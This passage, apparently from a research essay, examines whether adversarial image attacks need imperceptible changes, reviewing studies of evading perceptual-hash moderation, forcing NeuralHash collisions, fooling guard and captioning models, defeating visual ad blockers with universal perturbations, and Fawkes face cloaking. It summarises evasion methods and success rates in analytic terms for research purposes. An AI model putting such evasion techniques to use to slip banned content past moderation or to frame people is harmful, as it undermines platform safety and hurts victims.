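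The two studies used neural networks differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about them. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network they had designed their attack images to fool, so the images naturally produced large changes in its features. LPIPS draws on several layers, and Laidlaw and colleagues got their best result with a different network, AlexNet. Their correlation also compares averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about any single picture. People noticed one attack 9% of the time and another 27% of the time, though both had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5.

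In their tests of ℓ∞ attacks at standard budgets, people saw a difference in 7% of pairs when the limit was 2 steps out of 255, 11% at 4 steps and 39% at 8 steps. People also reported a difference in 4.1% of identical pairs, so changes limited to 2 steps were barely distinguishable from no change.

The 39% may understate how visible the change was, because these viewers were cautious about reporting differences. If their answers are treated as simple yes-or-no judgments, 39% against a false-alarm rate of 4.1% gives a d′ of about 1.46, which would mean roughly 85% correct in a forced-choice test. The conversion is rough because d′ in a same-or-different task depends on the rule people use to decide, as *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* explains. Even so, someone who knows that one of the two pictures is altered may easily find a change that most viewers fail to report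 in a quick comparison.

### Choosing the right viewer

A study can also show people the original without testing whether they notice a change. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that greatly change a picture's colours or texture. Workers saw the original and the altered picture together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean they could not tell which was real. But a worker may see that a car is red in one picture and blue in the other without knowing which colour is real. The result is therefore good evidence that the altered pictures are non-suspicious, but very weak evidence that they are indistinguishable from the originals.

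"Imperceptible" therefore has no meaning unless we know who is looking and what they are trying to do. Researchers often recruit viewers who suit an experiment but don't represent the people an attacker has to get past. Sen and colleagues discarded 26 of their 68 participants for failing strict attention checks. That makes sense when measuring the limits of human sight, but an attacker may face people as inattentive as those who were discarded. Sen and colleagues also recognise that a real inspector may not have the original for comparison.

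A study can be useful even if it doesn't test the people the attacker needs to fool. If careful people with the original in front of them can't find a change, someone scrolling past almost certainly won't, but if they do find it, the attack may still fool its intended viewers. It is a mistake, though, to test crowd workers for a second at a time and assume that the change would also get past a specialist who has an afternoon to examine it. For the dots on a licence plate, the useful experiment would briefly show plates to police officers who are used to reading them, at the distance of a following patrol car.

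## Do people who evade image moderation need the change to go unseen?

People who object to an altered picture on a social network usually object to what it shows, whereas a police officer who spots dots on a licence plate objects to the dots themselves. A moderator who sees a banned photograph will remove it whether the uploader has changed it invisibly, obviously or not at all. It is therefore unclear what an uploader would gain by hiding the change from people.

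### How a platform checks an upload

Large platforms check uploads in several stages. One stage compares each upload with pictures that the platform has already banned. An exact comparison would fail as soon as someone resized the file, so platforms use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from a picture in such a way that similar-looking pictures get similar codes. PDQ, Facebook's hash, is 256 bits long. If h(x) is the code of the upload and h(b) the code of a banned picture, the software reports a match when

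d(h(x), h(b)) ≤ T

Here d is the number of bits that differ and T is a threshold. Raising T catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

Matching finds only pictures that have already been banned, so platforms check new ones with classifiers trained on many examples of nudity, violence and so on. Users can report what the software misses, and human reviewers decide what to do about the reports. Facebook vice-president Guy Rosen wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company had about 15,000 reviewers in 2019.

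Rosen was explaining how these stages performed that March, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The classifiers missed the broadcast because Facebook had few similar videos to train them on. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, and hashed it so the matching software could block copies.

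People who see an upload want different things. Some want the content, like the boxing fans watching a pirated stream. Others are neutral, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them, where the viewers neither help nor try to stop the harasser. A third group would report the post, probably including the person in the pictures. The harasser needs that person to be recognisable, so the victim will recognise the picture too, however the harasser has altered it.

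### Altered pornography on Chinese platforms

The most direct evidence of what uploaders do comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). In 2018 the researchers collected 4,042,698 pictures from two Chinese sites that ban explicit content, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Advertisers post pornographic pictures there with a QR code or contact details, mostly to sell sexual products. The researchers wrote software to find pornographic advertisements that at least one of four widely used detectors missed. It found 4,353, and all four detectors missed 35.6% of them.

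The changes were easy to see. The advertisers added noise to 48.9% of the pictures, covered part of the body in 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%. They combined at least three kinds of alteration in 816 pictures. Their only limit was that a picture had to show enough to attract customers. Because the advertisers had to leave something of the person visible, the researchers' software found each person in a picture and examined that region separately.

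Yuan and colleagues then looked for the kind of attack that most research describes, a high-quality picture with almost imperceptible changes that escaped every detector. They found none, even when they included pictures without advertising. To check that their software was not overlooking such pictures, they made 200 with a standard research method. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, while their own software found 196.

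That check makes it more convincing that this search found nothing than that the one by Gilmer and colleagues did, though this search covers only one trade over a few months. On Twitter, the researchers found six comparable pictures among 80,000, and they attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship. The advertisers may also have lacked the skill to make invisible changes. If so, they might still have found such changes useful, but the study shows that they could run their business without them.

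Being noticed did hurt the advertisers. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted these pictures. The pictures also tended to disappear quickly, so the researchers had to keep revisiting the forums to catch them. The advertisers made up for this by posting in bulk, often from hijacked accounts, so when Baidu removed a copy, they lost only the views that copy had yet to receive. One picture appeared 4,171 times under the names of 251 users.

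### Re-uploads and pirated films

Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 or so, about a fifth, reached the site before Facebook took them down. Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video.

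Rosen blames two groups for the variants. A core of determined uploaders kept editing the video to defeat the matching software. Many other people unintentionally made it harder to match, for example by filming a television with a phone or recording their computer screen, sometimes with the browser's bookmarks toolbar showing. Facebook added software that matched the soundtrack and could recognise a copy even when the picture had changed too much to match.

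These figures do not rule out invisible changes, because a copy that looked just like the original would not count as visually distinct. Facebook did not say how many of the 300,000 copies came from people who were trying to evade detection. It later helped to fund research on telling those people apart from people who were not, and the NZ Herald quoted its explanation that people had shared edited versions "not always intentionally". A change that gets past the software by accident, such as a visible toolbar, does not have to be subtle.

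People who upload pirated films also make changes that viewers can see. In 2025 the research firm Adalytics found more than 9,000 alleged copyright violations on YouTube, including films still in cinemas. TechSpot reported that the videos had over 250 million views in total. Uploaders had cropped the films and manipulated the footage to get past YouTube's detection tools, according to The San Juan Daily Star, and YouTube then recommended some of the videos on users' homepages. India TV reported that some uploaders also reversed the footage. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier described pirates who filmed a television screen.

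A viewer can hardly miss changes like these, and the copyright owner would object just as much to a perfect copy.

### How much a small change achieves

Researchers usually set themselves a harder task than these uploaders face, because they try to evade the software while changing the picture as little as possible. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) did this for a proposal to police encrypted messages, under which software on the sender's phone would hash each picture before encryption and check the hash against a list of illegal pictures. They tested five hashing algorithms at three thresholds each, using harmless photographs, and assumed that an attacker could obtain the hash of any picture without knowing how the algorithm worked. They evaded a match for all but one of the pictures, a success rate above 99.9%.

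The obvious response is to raise the threshold so that the software also matches pictures that differ more. Jain and colleagues estimated how many false alarms this would cause on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017, if the list held 100,000 banned pictures. The number of false alarms is roughly the number of harmless pictures multiplied by the share the software wrongly flags.

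| Hash | False alarms a day, lowest threshold | False alarms a day, highest threshold | Pictures evading the highest threshold with a change the researchers call imperceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 1.6 billion | 73.4% |
| pHash | 2 million | 3.3 billion | 83.5% |
| dHash | 3 million | 796 million | 95.3% |
| pHash (continuous) | 18 million | 660 million | 100% |
| aHash | 175 million | 1.1 billion | 86.8% |

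Even at the lowest threshold, PDQ would raise a million false alarms a day. The estimate assumes that one picture in 10,000 is illegal, or 450,000 a day, so if PDQ caught them all, more than two thirds of the pictures it flagged would still be harmless. At the highest threshold, pHash would flag nearly three quarters of all harmless pictures, and the attack would still work.

The last column probably overstates how well the changes were hidden. Jain and colleagues counted a change as imperceptible if its root-mean-square size was at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, viewers often noticed a difference when no value changed by more than about a third of that. The changes to the hashed pictures were smoother, so they may be harder to see, but Jain and colleagues judged visibility by the measured size of the change and did not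 test viewers.

Someone who sends illegal pictures privately to a person who wants them hardly needs the change to go unseen. Nobody else sees the picture unless the software flags it, and the recipient will put up with a visible change. A higher threshold may force the sender to make a bigger change without stopping the exchange. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) similarly expect that more robust hashes would force attackers to alter pictures more, but that people would most likely still recognise the content.

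Attackers can still fool a scanner kept on the company's servers, where they can't examine it and can test only a few pictures. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, cites successful attacks under those conditions and notes that changes that confuse one hash are likely to confuse many others.

Music shows more clearly what an attacker gains when the change can be noticeable. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) altered 30-second clips of two hit songs, by Stevie Wonder and Kesha, without knowing how the detectors worked. On a scale where the recording's values run from 0 to 1, a maximum change of 0.03, which listeners would not easily notice, was enough to fool AudioTag, a free song-recognition service. Fooling YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploads for copyrighted material, required a maximum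 change of 0.10. Changes that large were "quite noticeable", although anyone could still recognise the songs immediately.

If the attackers had needed to stay inaudible, that requirement would have constrained them against YouTube but not against AudioTag. A pirate doesn't have to meet it, whether or not they know anything about machine learning. Random noise also fooled both systems, at 0.12 for AudioTag and 0.32 for YouTube, so an unskilled pirate could still succeed but would end up with worse sound than a skilled one. The researchers also made a version designed to sound like a remix, because its changes seemed more natural. This makes the music sound better but doesn't hide the alteration. The experiment used only two songs, so it shows that such attacks can work but gives little evidence of how often they would.

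### Newer moderation models

Attacks with small changes still work against recent hashes, especially when the attacker knows the system. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight neural-network hashes. Attackers with full knowledge of a hash succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, and attackers without it succeeded 20.6% of the time. The 20.6% rate is far below the one Jain and colleagues reported, partly because Sun and colleagues limited the size of the change in advance, while the earlier attack kept raising its limit until it succeeded. An uploader without full knowledge of the hash has good reason to try a larger change, because small ones fail about four times in five.

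Sun and colleagues also offer a defence that needs no retraining. The platform adds random noise to both pictures many times and takes the majority verdict on whether they match. It also makes an imperceptible change to each reference picture before publication, so that later copies are harder to push past the threshold. Here the defender needs the change to be hard to see, because people will look at the published picture. The defence reduced the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%.

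It also comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change with an ℓ2 distance below about 0.3 can break a match. That is a very small change, less than half the size of the slight brightening of the plain grey picture in the previous section. The guarantee does not cover cropping, rotation or colour changes in general. Sun and colleagues tested such edits separately and found that, for some hashes, better resistance to small changes came with worse resistance to ordinary edits. A platform that made that trade would weaken its defence against the attackers it sees every day to guard against a kind it has rarely seen.

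Some systems describe a picture in words and then check the words. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made captioning models produce a chosen description 94–96% of the time by altering 7 of the 577 patches the models divide a picture into. The chosen descriptions included slang that moderation filters do not recognise. The attack changes only about 1.2% of the picture's area, but even a small patch can be very conspicuous. Someone who wanted to get an offensive picture past a filter would not need to hide the patches from an audience that wanted to see the picture.

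### Staying up for weeks

An unnoticeable change doesn't help an uploader get a banned picture past people, even when the picture is meant to stay in public view for weeks. Stealth seems most likely to matter in that case, because the picture has to escape user reports and reviewers as well as software. But anybody who would report the original will also report an altered picture that looks the same. A reviewer with the banned picture on file will find the decision easier the more closely the two match.

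A covert uploader instead needs strangers either not to look at the image or to see something ordinary. Yuan and colleagues found a picture that showed different content on a white background than on a black one. If one version looked innocent, a stranger who saw it might find nothing to report. That would hide the content itself, and the innocent version would not have to resemble any particular original.

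CNN (2019) reported on copies of the Christchurch video that were still on Facebook about seven weeks after the attack. All were posted with Arabic text condemning it. The researcher who found them had searched in dozens of other languages without success. Readers may have been less inclined to report a post that shared their outrage, or Facebook may have been worse at checking posts in Arabic. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found copies a year after the attack, including some that people had filmed off a screen, sped up, set to music or turned black and white. We can't tell from the surviving copies how many similar ones Facebook removed, but a copy could last a year despite visible changes.

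A visible change is riskier when viewers cannot tell from the content that an upload is illicit. A company with a licence to show a film clip is unlikely to show it backwards, so a pirate posing as a licensed distributor would want to keep the changes modest. The clip would still only have to look like something a distributor might post, since few viewers remember the exact framing of the original.

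Over several weeks, the platform also has time to add each altered copy to its list of banned pictures, as Facebook and other companies did with the Christchurch variants. This should give the platform an advantage, because it acts after seeing the uploader's choice. Jain and colleagues tested how much this would help by making 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions' hashes typically differed from one another by about as much as the matching threshold, so banning one version would often fail to catch the next. A persistent uploader needs many different versions more than any single version that people can't distinguish from the original.

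### Making a harmless picture match a banned one

An attacker can also do the reverse and alter a harmless picture so that the software mistakes it for a banned one. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a hash for detecting child sexual abuse material in photographs before they reached iCloud. Apple never launched the scanning system, but researchers extracted the hash from a Mac and tested it. Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 pictures of dogs as a stand-in for the banned list and tried to alter 10,000 unrelated photographs so that each had exactly the same hash as one of the dog pictures. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs.

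The recipient of such a picture must suspect nothing, because the attack works only if the picture ends up among that person's files. Stealth is harder to achieve here than in an evasion attack. Avoiding an exact match requires changing only one of the hash's 96 bits, and the maximum change needed to do this averaged about half a step out of 255. To force a match, all 96 bits have to agree, which raised that average to about 40 steps. Most of the altered photographs contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

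The recipient has no original for comparison. The attacker can choose a starting photograph in which the patches hardly show, and Struppek and colleagues expect careful selection to improve both the success rate and the appearance. They also explored generating pictures from scratch to match a chosen hash, which would mean there was no original at all. The picture only has to avoid raising suspicion, and many people will save one with slightly odd colours.

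What happens after the match depends on the attacker's purpose. If the attacker wants to frame an innocent person, a reviewer may open the flagged file and find a picture of a dog. Hiding the change better doesn't help, because the picture has to look harmless to the recipient but criminal to the reviewer. An attacker who wants to swamp the system with false alarms doesn't mind if reviewers recognize each one, since checking it still takes up their time. Struppek and colleagues also worry that governments might spread altered political pictures to identify the people who keep them. In that case, whoever receives the alert may be working with the attacker.

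*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes a similar current attack on guard models. The attack made four such models reject harmless pictures in up to 84% of cases, even though the attackers did not know what text users would send with the pictures. They needed full access to the guard model, which is realistic when its developer has published it. As with NeuralHash, the attackers can choose their starting pictures, which in this case were landscapes, pets and everyday objects.

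The four questions separate these cases, as long as the second is whether people would act because of the change itself. If a reviewer would remove a banned picture because of what it shows, hiding the change would not help the uploader.

| Attack | Does a person see the picture before the attack pays off? | Would they act because of the change? | Could they notice it? | Is there an easier route than an invisible change? |
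|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising with pornography | Yes | No, only because of the content | Yes | Yes, visible distortion |
| Pirating a film | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes, cropping or a border |
| Sending banned pictures privately | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, any change the recipient accepts |
| Keeping a banned picture in public view | Yes | Seldom, mostly because of the content | Yes | Yes, an ordinary-looking cover or a sympathetic audience |
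| Making a harmless picture match a banned one | Yes | Yes, by not keeping it | Only if it looks odd | Usually, a better starting picture |
| Setting off a guard model | Yes | Yes, by not using it | Only if it looks odd | Usually, a better starting picture |

The answer "usually" leaves room for one difficult case. A government that wants to find everyone who keeps a particular photograph of a protest can't substitute a more convenient picture. Its targets may know the photograph well and have reason to be wary, and they could compare two copies if they suspected tampering. But a famous photograph circulates in many sizes and crops, often with blemishes from compression, so an altered copy would only have to look like another of these versions.

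## Is evading a visual ad blocker a counterexample?

Unlike people who watch a pirated film, who are on the uploader's side, people who install an ad blocker do not want to see the ad. An advertiser who gets past the blocker might therefore have a reason to hide any tampering from them. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) offered ad blocking as a direct reply to Gilmer and colleagues, calling it "a perfect example where this threat model is entirely appropriate". The threat model is the usual one, in which an attacker is given a particular input and may change it only imperceptibly.

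### How a blocker can work from appearance

Most ad blockers use filter lists, which are long sets of rules that volunteers write, and don't check what an ad looks like. Some rules stop the browser from contacting known advertising servers, and others hide parts of a page whose code matches a known pattern. Websites respond by changing their code.

A perceptual ad blocker tries to recognise ads by their appearance. Its inventors reasoned that a publisher can rewrite a page's code without visitors noticing, but can't change how an ad looks without annoying them or breaking the rules on labelling ads. The blocker divides the page into pieces, uses a classifier to decide which are ads, and hides those.

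Visual ad blockers differ mainly in how they divide the page. Ad-Highlighter, a research prototype, takes individual images from the page's code and searches them for the AdChoices logo, which many ad networks put on their ads. Din, Tigas and colleagues (*PERCIVAL*, 2019) built Percival into the Chromium and Brave browsers, where it classifies each image as the browser draws it. Its classifications matched those of EasyList, a widely used filter list, 96.76% of the time, and it slowed page drawing in Chromium by 4.55%. Sentinel used a neural network to draw boxes around the ads in a screenshot of the page. Its developer, Adblock Plus, asked Facebook users to send in pictures of their news feeds to train it.

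Tramèr and colleagues found that a blocker that depends partly on a page's code is easy to fool. CNN's website stored several logos in one image file and displayed only one at a time, which was enough to make Ad-Highlighter miss the logo. They concluded that a blocker has to work from the page as displayed, but this exposes it to adversarial examples.

### Why the usual rules seem to fit

An ad network has to deliver the campaign its client paid for, so it can't try one ad after another until one gets through. But it can study the classifier in advance, because the blocker runs on the user's computer and anyone can download it. Tramèr and colleagues also say that the user should be unaware of the attack.

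The point about access is realistic. The Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice notes that the filters of uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, are public on GitHub, so Facebook's owner, Meta, can see how they recognise its ads. The attacker can also prepare for as long as necessary, while the blocker must decide almost instantly and avoid hiding real content.

But a fixed ad and a known classifier explain only why the attacker would start from a given picture. Someone pirating a particular boxing match also starts from a given picture, and can still put a border around it. The case for invisibility therefore depends on what users would do if they noticed the change. Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks obey advertising rules and have reason to avoid disrupting people's browsing.

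### Seven classifiers and ten news sites

The researchers tested seven classifiers on material from ten leading news websites. Some examined single images, others examined frames (windows in a page that can show content from another server), and one examined the whole page. Sentinel was unreleased, so the researchers trained a similar detector as a substitute, using the same network design, YOLOv3. To keep the test fair, those who built the substitute did not communicate with those who attacked it.

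| Classifier | What it looks for | Change | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash | AdChoices logo | Up to three transparent rows or columns added | 100% |
| SIFT, which matches edges and corners | AdChoices logo with text | ℓ2 distance up to 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | ℓ2 distance up to 2.0 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 on frames | AdChoices logo | Up to 4/255 per pixel value | 100% |
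| ResNet on frames | Ad content | Up to 2/255 | 100% |
| Percival | Large ads | Up to 2/255 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 on whole pages | Ads in a screenshot | Publisher lays a 99% transparent mask over the page | 100% |
| YOLOv3 on whole pages | Ads on BBC pages | Publisher alters the background below an ad by up to 3/255 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 on whole pages | Ads on BBC pages | Ad network alters its own ads by up to 4/255 | 95% |

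The samples were small. The main whole-page test used 20 screenshots containing 30 visible ads. The paper's text also gives the ad network's success rate as 100% instead of 95%. Some classifiers missed many unaltered ads. The ResNet missed 21 of 39, so an advertiser facing it would often have needed no attack.

Tramèr and colleagues treated a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance as sufficient and did not ask viewers whether they could see the changes. That is reasonable for changes of 2 to 4 steps in photographs, since viewers tested by Laidlaw and colleagues reported such changes only slightly more often than they reported differences between identical pictures. It is less certain for the strip of white background below a BBC ad, which has no detail to hide a pattern.

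### One perturbation for every page

Neither attacker controls the whole screenshot. The publisher can't edit an ad that arrives from another company's server, and the ad network doesn't know what will surround its ad. Making a new perturbation for every combination of page and ad would be impractical. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a universal perturbation, which is a single change designed to work on many different inputs. To make the publisher's mask, they searched for the δ that minimises

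Σᵢ L(xᵢ ⊙ δ)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are 200 screenshots of news websites, and xᵢ ⊙ δ is a screenshot after the attacker has applied δ to the parts under their control. L measures how far the detector is from missing every ad. The detector considers 10,647 possible boxes on each page, and reports an ad wherever its confidence in a box exceeds a threshold τ of 0.5. The loss for one page is therefore

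L = Σ_b max(conf(b) − (τ − κ), 0)

where conf(b) is the detector's confidence in box b and κ is a safety margin. Once L reaches zero, every box is below the threshold and the detector reports no ads.

The publisher adds the result to the page as a 20-kilobyte tile, repeated across the screen, and visitors can still click on whatever lies underneath. If the mask has opacity α, a pixel value x under a mask value m becomes

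x′ = (1 − α)x + αm

Laying a mask value m over a pixel value x with opacity α changes the pixel value by α(m − x). A mask that is 99% transparent has an α of 0.01, so it can't change any value by more than 1% of the full range, or 2.55 steps out of 255. This single mask made the detector miss every ad in the 20 test screenshots, all from websites that had not appeared in training, and any publisher could reuse it.

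The ad network's task was harder. The detector identified ads mainly by the layout around them, so it was difficult to make a single perturbation for all ads on all websites. The 95% result is for a perturbation that the ad network could put on any of its ads, but only on BBC pages.

### What would a visible pattern cost?

When the attack works, someone with an ad blocker sees an ad. However faint the perturbation is, they can tell that the blocker has failed and may complain to its developers. The developers can then inspect the page's code, where the full-page mask is easy to find even if nobody can see it on the screen. Tramèr and colleagues expect blockers to look for such tricks, and they designed the BBC attacks partly as alternatives that are harder for the software and its developers to detect. The user objects to the ad itself, just as a moderator objects to a banned photograph,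 so making the perturbation invisible does not remove the objection.

A visible pattern would still make the page less attractive. Tramèr and colleagues assume that a publisher doesn't know in advance who is using a blocker, so every visitor would get the altered page. They cite a 2015 study that found 22% of web users blocking ads. Suppose, generously, that all of these people use a visual blocker and the attack always works. Let b be their share of visitors, and let c be the share of a visit's value that the publisher loses because the page looks worse. The publisher earns 1 − b without the attack and 1 − c with it, so a visible pattern is profitable if

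c < b

With b at 0.22, the publisher would gain from any pattern that reduced the value of a visit by less than 22%. An invisible pattern would earn more, but a visible one would still get the ads through. Keeping the pattern unobtrusive is therefore a quality requirement, and a fairly loose one under these assumptions.

Publishers may also be able to avoid showing the pattern to everyone. They can add a honeypot, a harmless page element that the blocker mistakes for an ad. If the element disappears, the page's code can infer that the visitor has a blocker. Tramèr and colleagues made a page footer that caused false detections on 19 of 20 pages. A publisher could use the footer to detect blockers, then show the pattern only to visitors who have one and would otherwise see no ads. The publisher would earn (1 − b) + b(1 − c), which is more than 1 − b as long as the pattern leaves those visits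 with any value.

Publishers also probably don't try hard to avoid bothering people who block ads. Many ask them to turn the blocker off, or shut them out until they do. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Facebook hid fake ad labels in ordinary posts so that blockers would remove the posts and break the site for their users. A company willing to do that would probably tolerate a little speckling. Advertisers may be more demanding, because they paid for a picture that makes the product look good, but that is also a concern about quality.

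The whole-page detector relies on layout, so a publisher might also evade it with a visible change, such as moving the ads. Visitors would see only a redesigned page. Some publishers can instead pay for whitelisting, which lets approved ads through. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how German courts upheld the right of blockers to charge for this.

An attacker evading a visual ad blocker has a fixed starting input and full knowledge of the classifier, a combination that Gilmer and colleagues had thought unusual alongside invisible changes. But this is a poor example of an attacker who needs people not to notice the change. Under their categories, the attack is content-preserving.

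### What the label has to show

Disclosure rules might give publishers a stronger reason to keep their changes unnoticeable. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission and similar agencies elsewhere require ads to be clearly recognisable, and the advertising industry adopted the AdChoices logo as part of its own rules. A publisher who blurred the word "Sponsored" until software couldn't read it would risk breaking the rules if people couldn't read it either.

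That requires only that the label be readable, even if it looks altered. Several versions of the AdChoices logo are in use, and one with a few stray pixels could still identify an ad. A visible change may therefore be lawful, although Tramèr and colleagues say their attacks are lawful because the changes are imperceptible. They also cite research showing that fewer than 27% of users understand what the logo means, so a slightly odd copy seems unlikely to alarm many users.

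### Hiding another person's post

A different attack on the whole-page detector more plausibly needs stealth. One Facebook user uploads a perturbed picture that makes the blocker hide someone else's post. The detector uses the entire screenshot to decide where each box goes, so the attacker can adjust the pixels in their own picture to maximise its confidence in a box around the other person's post. The blocker then removes whatever is in the box. Facebook's protections against one user deleting another's posts don't help, because the blocker has permission to alter everything on the page.

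Anyone who worked out what the picture did could report it, and Facebook might take it down, so the attacker would want it not to attract suspicion. But the attacker chooses which picture to post, and other users have no original to compare it with. A busy pattern or a piece of abstract art might be inconspicuous enough. People whose blockers hide the other post never see that post, so they have little reason to examine the picture beside it.

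### Invisibility cost the attackers almost nothing

Even if publishers do need to hide their changes, that need barely limited the attacks in these tests, since the faint changes already worked 95% to 100% of the time. It might limit attacks more against a classifier trained to resist small changes. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that such training would be enough to protect blockers, because it works only against limited kinds of change and attackers can switch to others. A publisher who could make visible changes would have even more options.

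The same was true of audio ads. AdblockRadio is a radio player that uses a neural network to detect ads, then lowers the volume or changes station. Tramèr and colleagues got the ads in its demonstration podcast past the detector by adding noise they describe as near-inaudible. The signal-to-noise ratio was 37 decibels, so the original sound had about 5,000 times the power of the noise. Listeners would put up with far more interference on an ordinary radio, though advertisers might not want to pay for an ad that noisy.

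### What blockers and publishers use now

Gilmer and colleagues asked for a real system worth attacking, and visual ad blockers have not become one on any large scale. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025), a review for the ad-blocking company AdGuard, looked at earlier attempts and found that no blocker based on machine learning had been widely adopted. Filter lists work well and volunteers maintain them for free, while specialised models are expensive to train and vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Topciu also built a prototype that sends screenshots to a general-purpose AI model. It was very accurate but took 10 to 15 seconds, too long for someone waiting to read a page. The experimental browser extension had 139 users, according to Chromeboard's *Ai Adblocker Experimental* (2025).

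eyeo, the company that makes Adblock Plus, moved away from analyzing images. Its *AI engineering the future of ad filtering* reports that models working directly on a page's HTML outperformed computer vision and were more robust. Cost is another obstacle. Ad-Shield's *Do Adblockers Use AI To Block Ads?* (2026) calculates that at half a cent per check, examining the 200 trillion ads that Adblock Plus claims to have blocked would have cost $1 trillion. Ad-Shield, which sells its services to publishers, and AdGuard, which sells a blocker, agree that filter lists still dominate, and their opposing interests make this fairly convincing. Faster and cheaper models could end that dominance.

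Publishers still rely on tricks in the page's code. In August 2026 the volunteers behind uBlock Origin stopped maintaining their filters for Facebook. Brinkmann (2026), in *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads*, attributes the decision to the mismatch between a small team and Meta's billions. Shopifreaks' *uBlock Origin stops maintaining its Facebook ad filters* (2026) relays users' reports that Facebook splits "Sponsored" into separate letters, puts each in its own piece of code, shuffles their order in the code and adds fake characters. Topciu had shown a similar disguise the year before.

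None of these accounts mentions a publisher altering an ad's pixels to fool a classifier. Publishers have almost no visual blockers to fool, so this is little evidence about whether they would need such changes to be invisible. The accounts do show that publishers have an easier way to evade the blockers people use. Meta can rearrange the code and leave the word "Sponsored" looking exactly as it did before, so the change is invisible without Meta having to limit a perturbation.

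## Do face-cloaking tools such as Fawkes need invisible changes?

Face cloaking reverses the roles in an attack on a visual ad blocker, where a company alters its pictures to fool an ordinary person's software. Here the model belongs to a company that collects photographs from the web without asking, and the "attacker" is someone who wants to post portraits of themselves without helping that company recognise them in the street. By 2020 one such company, Clearview AI, had gathered more than three billion pictures and built a search tool for the police. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, survey attacks that people use for their own protection, and argue that adversarial attacks are neutral tools whose effects depend on who uses them and why.

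In the earlier cases, the attacker usually altered the same picture that the model was meant to get wrong. A person who cloaks a portrait alters a picture that goes into the company's collection. The model is meant to get a later picture wrong, perhaps one from a security camera, which the person has no chance to alter.

### How Fawkes alters a portrait

Face recognition depends on a feature extractor, a neural network Φ that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, its features. Two photographs of one person should have similar features, and photographs of different people should not. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a free tool from the University of Chicago that gives a tracker (their word for whoever builds the unwanted model) the wrong features for its user. It works in four steps:

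1. The software averages the features of several people in a public collection of faces, and picks as its target the person who least resembles the user. In the paper's example, the actress Gwyneth Paltrow gets the actor Patrick Dempsey.
2. It pairs each of the user's photographs, x, with a photograph of the target, x_T, and searches for a cloak δ that moves the features of x towards those of x_T.
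3. The user posts the cloaked photographs, and removes their name from any uncloaked ones that friends have posted.
4. The tracker collects the cloaked photographs and trains a model on them.

The search in the second step is

minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ

Dist is the ℓ2 distance between the two lists of features, |δ| is the visible change measured by DSSIM, and the budget ρ is 0.007.

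The tracker's model now links Paltrow's name with features close to Dempsey's. When a camera photographs the real Paltrow, her features are closer to some third person's than to those stored under her name, so the model identifies her as that person. This requires the tracker's collection to include other people, though not necessarily Dempsey. In one test, the cloaks worked 68% of the time when the model covered only two people, and more than 99% of the time when it covered more than six.

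Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of ordinary, uncloaked photographs of the user that the model got wrong. Protection was 100% when the user and the tracker had the same feature extractor. Cloaks worked less well against other extractors, but generating the cloaks with networks trained to resist small changes raised protection to at least 95%.

They also tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one co-author, uploading 50 with cloaks and keeping 32 unaltered for the test. The ordinary cloaks gave 100% protection against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and none against Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks from the more resistant networks gave 100% against all three. These figures come from one person's face, so they are weak evidence of how well the cloaks would protect other people.

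### Changes that people could see

A DSSIM of 0.007 corresponds to an SSIM score of 0.986. Shan and colleagues call changes of this size barely detectable in a full-size picture, and note that earlier work had claimed that values up to 0.2 were imperceptible. They report no test with viewers, and the number alone is weak support for their claim, since even the swapped actors' faces in the study by Sharif and colleagues have a DSSIM of only 0.025.

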